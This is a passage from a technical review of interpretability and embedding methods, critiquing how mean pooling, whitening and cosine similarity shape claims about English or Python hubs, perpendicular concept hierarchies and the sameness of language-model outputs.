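Real tokens are not independent either. Tokens in a text about cooking probably deviate from the offset in similar ways, and averaging does not cancel the deviations they share. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) examined a different problem with averaging, in which texts with different token vectors have nearly the same mean. It found that modern text encoders mostly avoid this problem because the token vectors within each text lie close together. In such models, length should also affect the average less than the formula implies.

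### Experiments on code, translations and captions

To test the effect in real models, Mitra and Kumar ran solutions to 164 programming problems in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go through three CodeLlama models and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For each problem, they computed a "Python proximity", which is Python's similarity to another language minus that language's average similarity to all other languages, including Python.

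They then tried to predict this score from the length ratio, the smaller token count divided by the larger. The ratio alone explained between 52% and 75% of the variance, depending on the model. The depth of the programs' syntax and the share of tokens they had in common explained almost no additional variance.

For CodeLlama-7B, they repeated the analysis with linear CKA and with the RV coefficient, an older statistic for comparing two matrices. Both measures compare the token vectors without averaging them. The coefficient in the table is the change in Python proximity, in standard deviations, when the length ratio rises by one standard deviation.

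| Measure | Variance explained | Coefficient of the length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of averaged vectors | 72% | +0.86 |
| RV coefficient | 30% | +0.51 |
| Linear CKA | 13% | −0.37 |

Mitra and Kumar conclude that Python looks like a hub under cosine and like an outlier under CKA.

The effect also appeared in ordinary language. In Mistral-7B, the length ratio explained 23% of the variance in cosine similarity across 442 French-English sentence pairs and 33% across 428 German-English pairs. It explained less than 1% of the variance in CKA for either language pair.

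Their last test used CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They compared 400 captions of different lengths with one image of random noise. Length explained 21% of the variance when they took the caption's vector from its final token, as CLIP normally does, and less than 1% when they used mean pooling. They attribute this to CLIP's lower anisotropy. But the formula assumes that both vectors contain the same offset, which may not be true of a caption and an image, so the result is weak evidence for or against the theory.

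### The formula makes compact languages look distant

Under the formula, shorter texts have lower cosines. Python's solutions are the shortest, so length alone should make Python look less similar to the other languages than they look to each other, which would hide a Python hub rather than create one.

The positive coefficient of 0.86 is consistent with this. With the values from the random-vector test and 100 tokens for each solution in the other three languages, Python's proximity would be −0.11 if its solution had 30 tokens and −0.02 if it had 80. Proximity rises with the length ratio, as it does in the experiment, but it is negative in both cases.

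Mitra and Kumar write that Python's short solutions inflate its similarity to the other languages. This confuses a slope with an average. A slope across 164 problems shows that Python looks closer on problems where its solution is nearly as long as the others. It can't show whether Python is closer than Java on average, which a claim about a hub requires. Their tables give slopes and shares of variance, but no average similarities for pairs such as Java and Go to compare with Python's.

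If French sentences take more tokens than their English translations, averaging also lowers the cosine of English with other languages. A study that found English to be central by this measure would have found it despite this bias.

### Problems with the CKA comparison

Mitra and Kumar treat the CKA result as the corrected estimate, but it's unclear what they computed, because the formula they print has no centering step. They say an offset doesn't affect CKA because CKA is invariant to invertible linear maps. But linear CKA isn't invariant to all such maps, as *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes, and adding an offset isn't a linear map anyway. An offset doesn't affect CKA only because centering removes it. Elsewhere, they write that linear CKA is not translation-invariant, which is true only if the centering step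 is missing.

The two alternative measures, linear CKA and the RV coefficient, also contradict each other. One has a coefficient of −0.37 and the other +0.51 on the same problems and model. Kornblith and colleagues note that the two measures are the same quantity, so the calculations must have differed in some other way, such as the centering or the choice of tokens. Mitra and Kumar attribute the RV coefficient's sensitivity to length to its normalization, but the CKA formula they print has the same normalization.

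Switching from cosine to CKA changed both the measure and the tokens being compared. The cosine used every token, but CKA needs matched rows, so for CKA the paper used only tokens that appear in the same written form in both texts. The reversal is narrower than the abstract suggests. When the paper replaced the proximity score with Python's raw similarity to the other languages, length explained less than 0.1% of the variance in CodeLlama-7B's CKA scores, and the negative relationship largely vanished.

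In Mistral-7B, the average CKA was 0.9997 for both language pairs, which Mitra and Kumar interpret as nearly complete convergence between languages. If the vectors weren't centered, a large offset would produce such a score even for unrelated sentences. If they were centered, the small number of tokens could be responsible. Mitra and Kumar required only three shared tokens per sentence pair, and two unrelated sets of three random vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have a centered CKA above 0.999. Scores this close to the maximum also leave little variation for length to explain, so the absence of a length effect doesn't show that CKA corrected anything.

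CodeLlama-7B averaged 0.65 on the code problems and CodeLlama-13B averaged 0.997. A comparison with mismatched solutions would show whether the larger model really represents the languages more similarly.

### What the criticized studies measured

Mitra and Kumar say that four studies relied on the cosine of averaged vectors. Only one of them did, and it makes no claim about Python as a hub. Their reference list gives the two studies on code different titles from the papers discussed below, but the authors, year and subject match.

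In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens, which converts a vector from a middle layer into word probabilities as if it came from the last layer. They asked Llama-2 to translate, repeat or fill in single words, and examined only the vector of the prompt's last token. When the 70B model translated into Chinese, no language stood out in layers 1 to 40. English words were the most probable in layers 41 to 70, and Chinese words were the most probable in the last ten layers. The researchers also used cosines to measure how closely a vector aligns with the model's output vocabulary, but they did this one token at a time and never averaged vectors across the tokens of a text.

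They also drew a more cautious conclusion than Mitra and Kumar attribute to them. In their view, the middle layers represent concepts that are closer to English words than to Chinese ones, but do not translate into English as such.

Tokenization may still affect this result in another way. When the task was to repeat a word, Chinese rose together with English, while in the other languages English rose first. Wendler and colleagues suggest this is because all the Chinese words they chose were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words and 13% of the Russian.

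Schut and colleagues applied the logit lens to whole generated sentences. GPT-4o judged whether an English equivalent of each word appeared in the decoded layers. For Mandarin, an equivalent appeared for 41% of words in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages, and for 71% in Gemma-2-27B, which was trained mainly on English. English equivalents appeared more often for nouns and verbs than for grammatical words.

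They also added steering vectors, which push a model's output toward a topic. Vectors made from English text generally worked better than those made from text in the output language. They used cosine to compare steering vectors across languages, but a steering vector is a difference between two activations, so any offset the two share cancels out.

In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closer to the criticized method. Besides using the logit lens, they averaged vectors, giving later tokens more weight, and compared the averages by cosine. But they used the cosines only to rank matches, and their score is the share of code snippets that are more similar to their own translation than to any other snippet. Every comparison stays within the same two languages, so a difference in length between the languages largely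 cancels. Differences in length between individual snippets can still matter, because longer snippets tend to have higher cosines. C# aligned best with the other languages overall and Python worst, the opposite of what we would expect if Python were the hub.

Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, used the cosine of averaged vectors to find the layers in which the same function looks most alike in different programming languages. They found the highest similarity in layers 8 to 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, which they describe as independent of any particular language.

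Length cannot easily explain this pattern, because the texts are the same in every layer. Anisotropy could, since the offset may be larger in some layers than in others. Centering or a comparison with unrelated functions would test this, but the method that Yin and colleagues describe includes neither. As further evidence, they report that a simple classifier had the most trouble recovering the code's grammar at layer 9, within the same range.

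### English without averaging

Newer evidence for an English bias comes from changing a model's activations and observing the output. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, took sentences that Gemma-3-4B translates well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the last token's vector from the successful prompt into the failing one, one layer at a time.

Copying the layer 16 vector from the successful prompt for English output switched most outputs to English. A vector from an unrelated sentence worked just as well, so the vector carried the language but not the content. From layer 17, only the vector from the matching sentence improved the translation's content. The choice of a specific non-English language took effect around layer 24.

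One control was the average vector of all the successful prompts. Averaging cancels the differences between vectors and leaves a shorter one, so the researchers rescaled it to the usual length. Otherwise, the averaged vector could have failed only because it was too short.

The switch at layer 16 doesn't prove that a translation into Swedish passes through English, because these successful prompts had asked for English. But the switch comes at a later layer for other languages, which suggests that the model treats English differently. Qian and Scherrer found the same order of stages in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Together with the logit lens and steering results, these findings are good evidence of an English bias in the models tested, and text length doesn't affect this evidence through mean pooling.

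### Python after controlling for length

The case for Python as a general hub is much weaker. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* tested the idea in three code models and 11 programming languages, controlling for anisotropy and length.

Even after centering, pairs of languages that differed more in length were less similar, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.49 in absolute value. In Qwen2.5-Coder, the correlation between a language's average code length and its similarity to English descriptions reached 0.96 in absolute value in some layers. The offset in Mitra and Kumar's formula can't be the cause, because centering removes it. Compact languages also tend to be high-level scripting languages, so with only 11 languages it is hard to separate the effect of length from that of style.

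The study therefore kept only solutions of 200 to 800 characters. This reduced the length gap between the languages with the shortest and longest solutions from a factor of six to 1.61, but the remaining Python programs were unusually long and the Rust ones unusually short. No language was consistently central across the three models. Ruby, Kotlin, Python and JavaScript were closest to English descriptions, while Java, C, C++ and Go were farthest.

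A second test, without the length restriction, mapped texts into the vector space of a third programming language and checked whether solutions to the same problem could still be matched. Python ranked tenth of the 11 languages as the intermediate space for matching code with code, but second, after Ruby, for matching English descriptions with code. The researchers imposed these mappings, so the test shows which spaces are useful for matching, not which ones a model passes through.

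The study also cites behavioral evidence that code models often drift into Python when asked for another language. It attributes this to Python's closeness to English, which would make Python prominent when people describe a program in words without making it the center of the other programming languages.

The four models that Mitra and Kumar tested may still have a Python hub. To find out, researchers could center the vectors, average the same number of tokens from each solution, and report the mean similarity for every pair of languages.

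## Are related concepts at right angles? What whitening builds into the answer

Whitening equalizes the variance in every direction, so it can change the angle between any two vectors. A group at the University of Chicago used it to argue that language models arrange related concepts at right angles, with "animal" perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "bird". Critics then found the same arrangement among categories they had filled with random words.

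### Concepts as directions

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a concept, such as whether a text is in English or French, as a direction in its activation space. If so, researchers can detect the concept by measuring how far an activation extends along that direction, or steer the model by adding a vector along it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a substantial fraction of earlier work simply assumes the hypothesis to justify such tools.

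Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, tried to make the idea precise for the last step of a language model. At that step the model has turned the text so far, x, into a context vector λ(x). It also has a fixed output vector γ(y) for each word y in its vocabulary. The probability that y comes next is

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

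A concept can have a direction in either space. The output-vector differences "queen" − "king" and "woman" − "man" should be parallel, and their common direction can be used to measure how strongly a context favors the female word. The difference between the context vectors for "She is the monarch of England" and "He is the monarch of England" gives a direction for steering.

Training does not determine the angles in either space, because both have the gauge freedom that Cain demonstrated between layers. If we apply an invertible matrix to the output vectors, a matching change to the context vectors keeps all the probabilities the same. Adding the same vector to every output vector also preserves the probabilities, because it shifts every word's score by the same amount. Park and colleagues therefore saw no obvious reason to expect the ordinary inner product to reflect meaning.

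### The causal inner product

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" uses a causal inner product, which reflects meaning in the sense that it makes the directions of any two causally separable concepts perpendicular. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and gender qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-or-French and English-or-Russian do not qualify.

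To find such a product, Park and colleagues assumed that separable concepts are independent across the vocabulary. Learning that a randomly chosen word is French, for example, reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption led them to

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. Whitening the output vectors and then taking the ordinary inner product gives the same result.

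Whitening has several advantages. It leaves the model's predictions unchanged as long as the context vectors undergo the matching change. It also makes the direction used to measure a concept and the direction used to steer it the same vector, so researchers can build a steering vector from word pairs, which are much easier to find than prompts that differ in exactly one concept. Like other results from fully whitened data, the inner product does not depend on the model's arbitrary coordinates.

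However, the definition requires separable concepts to be at right angles, so those angles are not a discovery about the model. The definition also leaves d numbers free in a space of d dimensions. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 and acknowledged that they had no principle for choosing. Their covariance gives every vocabulary entry the same weight, so an obscure word counts as much as "the". Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that the cosines researchers offer as evidence for the hypothesis require an inner product, although the hypothesis itself does not. They ask researchers to specify which changes of coordinates count as leaving a representation the same.

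Later work has adopted the whitened space, including *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) and *When Language Representations Interact* (2026). The second paper treats a causal inner product near zero as a sign that two concepts are approximately separable. This doesn't follow from the definition, which makes separable concepts perpendicular but allows other concepts to be perpendicular too. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

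### Animals, mammals and birds

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory from contrasts to categories. They gave each category a vector ℓ that has the same inner product b with every word in the category and an inner product of zero with every other word. They set the vector's squared length to b as well. From this they derived that a parent category is perpendicular to the step from parent to child:

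ℓ(animal) ⊥ ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal)

The reasoning is that making a text more likely to be about animals should not change the odds that it is about mammals rather than other animals. A set of categories such as {mammal, bird, fish, reptile} then forms a polytope, a flat-sided solid with one category's vector at each corner.

The team tested this on WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. For the language model Gemma-2B, they used 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words each. They estimated the vectors with a form of linear discriminant analysis, which finds a direction that separates a category's words from the rest while keeping the category's words close together. The cosines between parents and steps were close to zero, as predicted, and the results for LLaMA-3-8B were largely the same.

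They also added a plant-to-animal vector to the context vectors. This raised the log odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, but changed the log odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06, with a standard deviation of 1.22. The small change is weak evidence, because a random direction would have changed the reptile-mammal log odds about as little. Whitened vectors have a variance of 1 in every direction, so along a random direction, the differences between random pairs of words average zero with a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The large change is more informative, although the team had estimated the vectors from the same words.

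### Categories of nonsense

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the team's public code on other word lists in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, which expands an earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. One list grouped words under six emotions. Another had five categories of about a hundred random words each, including a category that began with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The nonsense categories produced the same right angles and polytopes as the animal categories. The animal categories also produced them when they replaced Gemma's output vectors with random, untrained ones. Golechha and colleagues concluded that both findings are a trivial consequence of whitening and high dimension.

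A reader of the critique explained why the two-dimensional plots were almost certain to look as they did. The words for mammals also help determine the "animal" axis, so they land on the positive side of both axes. The same is true of any nonsense category and its parent.

The critics' argument is exact when a model has at least as many dimensions as words. Let the n output vectors be the rows of a matrix Γ, and suppose that none of them is a combination of the others. Whitening without centering uses the matrix M = ΓᵀΓ/n. The inner products between the whitened words are then

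Γ M⁺ Γᵀ = n Γ (ΓᵀΓ)⁺ Γᵀ = n I

where the plus sign means the inverse within the directions that the words occupy, and I is the identity matrix. All words are therefore perpendicular and equally long. With centering, which Park and colleagues use, every cosine is −1/(n − 1) instead of zero. But their theory allows any choice of origin, and moving it restores the right angles.

Now rescale the words to length 1 and invent any parent category of p words, with a child category of q of those words. The average of a category's words meets the definition of its vector. The parent's squared length is p × 1/p² = 1/p, and its inner product with the child is q × (1/q) × (1/p) = 1/p. Therefore

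ℓ(parent) · (ℓ(child) − ℓ(parent)) = 1/p − 1/p = 0

This does not depend on what the words mean. Golechha and colleagues illustrate it with a six-letter vocabulary in which a, b and c are "bleggs" and the letter a is also a "lant", a kind of blegg.

Gemma-2B has 256,000 vocabulary entries and only 2,048 dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular. For such models, the critics rely on the fact that random directions are nearly perpendicular. If we rotate the space so that one of two random unit vectors lies along the first axis, their cosine is the other vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, and the typical size of the cosine is

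1/√d

This is 0.022 for Gemma-2B and 0.016 for LLaMA-3-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions.

Whitening brings trained vectors to the chance level too. If the rows of G are the n whitened d-dimensional vectors, then GᵀG = nI, so the squared inner products over all pairs of words add up to n²d and average d. The average squared length is also d. The root-mean-square inner product is therefore √d, which is 1/√d of the average squared length, whatever the model has learned. Individual pairs can still have large cosines.

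However, chance alone does not explain the result for hierarchies. If a parent and a child had unrelated vectors of equal length, their vectors would be nearly perpendicular. But the parent's vector and the step from parent to child would have a cosine of about −0.71, because the step is the child's vector minus the parent's. In the proof, this cosine is zero because the child's words also belong to the parent.

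The polytopes are even less surprising. Four random points in 2,048 dimensions almost never lie in one plane, and any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron.

### Park's reply and the new controls

Park agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines, and the team added several before publishing the paper at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025.

Park also corrected the emotion example. The critics had expected words for joy to fall on the negative side of the sadness axis, and found them around zero. But their plot did not use a vector for joy. When Park estimated one from their word lists, it had a cosine of 0.22 with sadness, about ten times the chance level. A positive value fits the theory, because joy and sadness share an "emotion" component, just as mammals and birds share an "animal" component. The theory does not require opposites to point in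 opposite directions. Park also reported a cosine of 0.68 between sadness and the difference sadness − joy, to show that these two are not perpendicular. This adds little, because the cosine would be 0.71 if joy and sadness were themselves perpendicular and equal in length.

On the polytopes, Park replied that the contribution was to give category vectors a length, and that the polytopes follow from this. The testable prediction is that each category's words gather at its corner, but Park acknowledged that they are somewhat scattered in practice. The published plot also uses words that the team had used to estimate the corners. When there are fewer words than dimensions, a fit can place almost any set of words near its own corner.

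The new controls for the hierarchies were more substantial. One replaced each parent with a randomly chosen category. Another shuffled the output vectors among the words, so that categories kept their sizes and subsets but lost their meaning. A child category might then contain "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and its parent the same three words plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". The team ran the shuffled test once with all the words and once with a separate random 70% of the words for each category, so that some of the child's words were missing from the parent's sample.

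| Output vectors | Parent | Words used | Cosine of parent and step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | All | Near 0 |
| Real | Random | All | Far from 0 |
| Shuffled | Real | All | Near 0 |
| Real | Real | Separate 70% samples | Near 0 |
| Shuffled | Real | Separate 70% samples | About −0.2 |

The random parents show that high dimension isn't the whole explanation, but unrelated vectors would have failed this test too, for the reason given above. The shuffled words confirm the critics' main point, that set inclusion is enough to produce right angles. Park and colleagues derive this themselves in an appendix, using random vectors and averages.

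Their case for meaning therefore rests on the split samples. They write that a cosine of −0.2 is highly nontrivial in so many dimensions, and it is about nine times the chance level. But random perpendicular word vectors would give a similar value. If each category's vector is the average of a 70% sample of such words, the expected cosine is −0.24 when the parent has twice as many words as the child, and −0.19 when it has three times as many. It is negative because the parent's average contains sampling noise that the child's does not share, and subtracting the parent leaves that noise with a minus sign.

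Real categories can avoid this effect if their words have a component in common that outweighs the noise. The split test is good evidence of such a component, but it doesn't show that the parent has to be meaningful. Suppose we merge mammals and tools into an invented parent category. If the two have equally many words and average vectors M and T, the parent is (M + T)/2 and the step to mammals is (M − T)/2. Their inner product is

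(‖M‖² − ‖T‖²)/4

which is zero when M and T are equally long. The invented parent would pass, and splitting the samples would not expose it, because mammals and tools are each coherent. None of the published controls tests this case.

The ICLR version also reports the test with centering but no whitening, and the cosines are not close to zero. This result is consistent with both the theory, under which right angles should appear only with the causal inner product, and the critics' view that whitening creates them.

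Other results in the paper are stronger evidence that Gemma's output vectors reflect meaning. When the team estimated a category's vector from 70% of its words, the remaining 30% also scored close to the expected value, while random words scored near zero. With shuffled vectors, the held-out words scored near zero too. The vectors for sibling categories, such as mammals and birds, had substantial cosines with each other, which vanished after shuffling. Because these sibling vectors are not perpendicular, neither whitening nor high dimension can easily explain this second result.

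The method still covers only part of what alignment researchers want to study. It relies on lists of single words, and Golechha and colleagues note that it is unclear how to define truthfulness or sycophancy with such lists. Park and colleagues also acknowledge that whitening the output vectors applies only to the model's final layer.

### When leaving out whitening inflates a score

The opposite error is also possible. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) ask whether image models represent a picture as a sum of separate parts, such as one vector for its shape and another for its color. They argue that a model needs this structure to recognize familiar concepts in new combinations. They measure the structure by averaging the vectors of all images that share a value, such as "red", and computing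 how much of the total variance the sums of these averages explain (R²).

A direction with a large variance can dominate R² and hide a failure elsewhere. The researchers demonstrated this with constructed examples that had two concepts in two dimensions:

| Constructed representation | R², unwhitened | R², whitened |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sum of two concept vectors | 1 | 1 |
| Partly a sum, with noise | 0.813 | 0.509 |
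| Second concept missing entirely | 0.991 | 0.564 |

In the last example, an analyst who skipped whitening would report an almost perfect sum for a representation with no information about one of its two concepts. R² can also mislead after whitening, because it is then the plain average of the scores in the two directions. A value of 0.564 can mean that one direction scores almost 1 and the other about 0.13, which random noise can reach when there are few images per value.

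Whitening could also have distorted the results of this study, because it magnifies directions with little variance, which may contain only noise. Uselis and colleagues guarded against this by first keeping only the directions that simple classifiers used to recognize the concepts. In real models, including CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, the whitened R² was between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. The researchers describe this as partial structure.

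In the original space, without whitening, directions for different concepts had an average absolute cosine of 0.09 to 0.12 in trained models, compared with 0.32 in an untrained one. Whitening cannot have produced this difference. The cosines in trained models are still well above the chance level for random directions, so the concept directions are only partly perpendicular.

### Whitened against plain geometry

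Whitening could still be justified by a practical benefit, but it showed no clear advantage in one test of transferring concepts between languages. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, rotated one language's space onto another's to transfer a concept's direction. They compared the transferred direction with the one they had measured in the second language, with and without whitening. Whitening gave the better result in 50.3% of comparisons across 17 models and four language pairs.

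They also built fake covariance matrices with the same variances as the real ones but in random directions. The fake matrices did better than plain geometry in 51.0% of comparisons. The average gain in cosine was 0.0009 with the real matrices and 0.0010 with the fake ones. For this task, the directions that are supposed to reflect meaning made no measurable difference.

The test is less direct than it looks, because its whitening differs from Park's. Acharya and colleagues present their matrix as a version of Park's, but they did not subtract the mean, and they added 0.1 to every variance to stabilize the calculation. If most of the variances are much smaller than 0.1, the real and fake matrices are both close to a multiple of the identity, and both methods are nearly equivalent to using ordinary Euclidean geometry. That would also explain the small gains.

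Another of their findings fits the causal inner product better than they suggest. Word differences such as "queen" − "king" lay more in the high-variance directions of the output space than random word differences did, while concept directions taken from the models' activations lay mostly toward the low-variance end. Park's theory implies such a shift toward low variance, though they interpret it as a rotation that happens during processing. In the theory, the steering direction is Cov(γ)⁻¹ times the word direction, and this multiplication shrinks the high-variance part.

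Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, estimated directions for truthfulness and utility in LLaMA-2 from pairs of contrasting prompts and found that whitening made almost no difference to them. They attribute this to the variance of the output vectors already being spread fairly evenly. However, whitening affects their final formula only by changing the length by which they divide each pair's difference before adding the differences up. The directions could change much only if whitening greatly changed the relative lengths of these differences, so the similar results are weak evidence about angles.

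In other models, the variance of the output vectors is much less even across directions. Acharya and colleagues report that the largest variance is 2,600 to 284,000 times the smallest, depending on the model. Whitening can therefore change the angles in one model far more than in another.

Whitening can reveal structure when a few large directions would otherwise dominate the score, provided the small directions it magnifies contain more than noise. In a test of whether vectors are perpendicular, whitening itself produces part of the result, and repeating the same steps with a shuffled vocabulary shows how much. In the original test of hierarchies, this effect was large enough to account for the right angles regardless of what the words meant.

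## Scoring outputs with embeddings: arbitrary cosines and a test that could not fail

An embedding model, or encoder, turns a whole text or image into a single vector, called its embedding. Researchers use these vectors to judge the outputs of other models when human judges would be too slow or expensive. They can estimate quality by an answer's closeness to a good reference answer, diversity by the average distance between many answers to one question, and novelty by the distance from another model's answers. To detect unusual or machine-made images, they measure how far an image's embedding is from those of ordinary photographs.

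Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) collected 21 measures of diversity in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* and found that "Remote-Clique" means the sum of all pairwise distances in one paper and their average in another. The most common measure, mean pairwise distance, did worse than several alternatives at detecting how many topics a dataset covers, how evenly it covers them and how much the topics differ.

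### Do language models all give the same answers?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models, collected 50 answers per request from each model, and embedded the answers with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. For answers from different models, the similarity averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. The researchers see a long-term safety risk in this, because people who rely on such models might come to think alike.

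They report no centering, but it would have little effect here. Unrelated answers have a cosine of about 0.11 in this encoder, so centering would increase all distances by roughly 12% without changing their order.

Choosing what to compare 0.8 with is harder. Jiang and colleagues report cosines between 0.1 and 0.2 for answers to different requests, which the current version of their paper calls a reference for the scale rather than a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses the original team's data to compute a stricter reference, the cosine between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median was 0.70 when a language model sorted the ideas and 0.72 when a clustering algorithm did. A cosine of 0.8 is 78% of the way from unrelated answers to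 identical ones, but only about a third of the way from answers with different ideas to identical ones.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a smaller effect survives. Between 20% and 32% of their different-idea pairs have a similarity above 0.8, compared with 61.2% in the original study. This comparison may mix two units, because the original text describes the 61.2% as a share of response pairs, but the chart it refers to appears to count requests by their average similarity. The stricter reference also leaves out every pair that shares an idea, even though people share ideas too, such as the ancient metaphor "time is a river".

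Human answers to the same prompts are therefore the more useful baseline. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) used 390 prompts in 13 languages, about three human answers per prompt, and 23 models.

| Two answers to the same prompt | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.857 |
| From two different models | 0.750 |
| From two different people | 0.657 |

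The normalization the paper reports, scaling each vector to length 1, has no effect on a cosine. Its other checks are more informative. The paper repeats the same-model comparison with two other encoders and with a count of shared four-character strings. Each time, a model's answers were more alike than people's in all 13 languages. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, but cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the gap in similarity.

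The fairest comparison, different models against different people, has less support because Davey and colleagues report it only for the first encoder and without the length limit. Length or the choice of encoder could therefore explain part of the 0.093 gap between models and people, though the other results make it unlikely that they explain all of it.

Encoders often agree with each other, but they can also miss the same differences. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), a study of creative generation, found that novelty and diversity scores from three encoders correlated with each other at 0.87 to 0.99 across experimental conditions. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026), none of the four encoders reliably detected when two solutions to a math problem took different approaches. Davey and colleagues found that some very small models looked diverse in Japanese and Basque because they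 were producing gibberish.

Thresholds often have even less justification. *PLURAL* (2026), a dataset for aligning models with people's values around the world, counts two generated questions as too similar if their cosine similarity exceeds 0.75. Only 3.3% of 150,070 pairs exceeded it. The stated justification for the threshold is a manual inspection of two questions at that level.

### Cosines that training leaves undetermined

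These evaluations assume that the angles between embeddings reflect similarity. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that these angles can be arbitrary for some models. They studied matrix factorization, a method behind many recommender systems. It gives each user a vector p and each item, such as a film, a vector q, and predicts the user's interest in the item as the inner product p · q.

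Multiplying one coordinate of every user vector by 10 and dividing the same coordinate of every item vector by 10 leaves all predictions unchanged. If the rows of P are the users, the rows of Q are the items and D is any invertible diagonal matrix, then

(PD)(QD⁻¹)ᵀ = PQᵀ

This is the same gauge freedom that Cain demonstrated between layers. An example with two users and two films shows how it affects the cosine. In every row of this table, the first user's predicted scores for the films are 4 and 2, and the second user's are 2 and 4.

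| Users | Films | Cosine of the films |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), (3, −1) | (1, 1), (1, −1) | 0 |
| (0.3, 1), (0.3, −1) | (10, 1), (10, −1) | 0.98 |
| (30, 1), (30, −1) | (0.1, 1), (0.1, −1) | −0.98 |

If both films have first coordinate s and their second coordinates stay at 1 and −1, their cosine is (s² − 1)/(s² + 1). Every value between −1 and 1 is possible, and the predictions give no reason to prefer any of them.

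Whether training settles the matter depends on its regularization, a penalty that keeps the model's numbers small. Steck and colleagues compare two common penalties. One applies only to the product of the model's two matrices, which rescaling doesn't change, so the cosines stay arbitrary. The other applies to each set of vectors separately:

λ(‖P‖² + ‖Q‖²)

This penalty gives a unique solution, apart from rotations, which don't change cosines. A unique cosine can still be a poor measure of similarity. If the scores in the example are the training data, the films' cosine is 2/(4 − λ) for λ up to 2. It is close to 0.5 for a very small penalty, 0.67 for λ = 1 and 1 for λ = 2. Developers usually choose λ to improve predictions, but λ also determines how similar the films look. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the unique solution gives the best similarities in practice.

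The researchers also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known groups. They rescaled the same trained model in three reasonable ways and got very different maps of which items were similar, but they compared the maps by eye and reported no score.

### What unit length fixes

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the fault lies with training. If training requires every item vector to have length 1, rescaling the coordinates would normally break that rule, so the arbitrary D is no longer available. Dividing by the length after training does not help, because the cosines in the table already include that step. For vectors of length 1,

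1 − cos(u, v) = ½‖u − v‖²

so cosine and Euclidean distance also give the same nearest neighbors.

Bouhsine's proof overlooks that stretching one coordinate while shrinking another can leave a vector's length at 1. The film vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have length 1 and a cosine of 0. The vectors (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5) also have length 1, but their cosine is 0.5. With suitable user vectors, both pairs give the scores in the example. The argument still works for most realistic datasets, because thousands of varied items would almost always rule out such a rescaling.

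The two papers disagree less than the reply's title suggests. Steck and colleagues had already attributed the problem to the freedom in training rather than to cosine similarity itself, and had proposed training on cosine similarity as one remedy.

Several widely used encoders meet the condition. Bouhsine lists the image models SimCLR and MoCo, the face-recognition methods ArcFace and SphereFace, CLIP, and sentence-transformers, a library of text encoders. The models in that library were trained in different ways, so users need to check the one they have. Recommender systems trained on plain inner products do not meet the condition. For text-embedding-3-small, the encoder used in the hivemind studies, Schaeffer and colleagues cite an OpenAI paper on contrastive training, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes others apart. That encoder therefore probably meets the condition.

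Scaling embeddings to unit length still leaves the choice of origin open. CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in two separate cones, so *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) subtracts one mean from the image embeddings and another from the text embeddings, then rescales the results to length 1. The cosine between an image and a caption then depends on which images and words were used to compute the means.

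### The length of a whitened vector as a likelihood

Cosine ignores length, but another family of scores uses nothing else. These methods whiten the embeddings and take the squared length of each whitened vector w as a sign of how improbable the input is. If the d coordinates of w were independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1, the probability density φ would satisfy

−log φ(w) = ½‖w‖² + (d/2) log 2π

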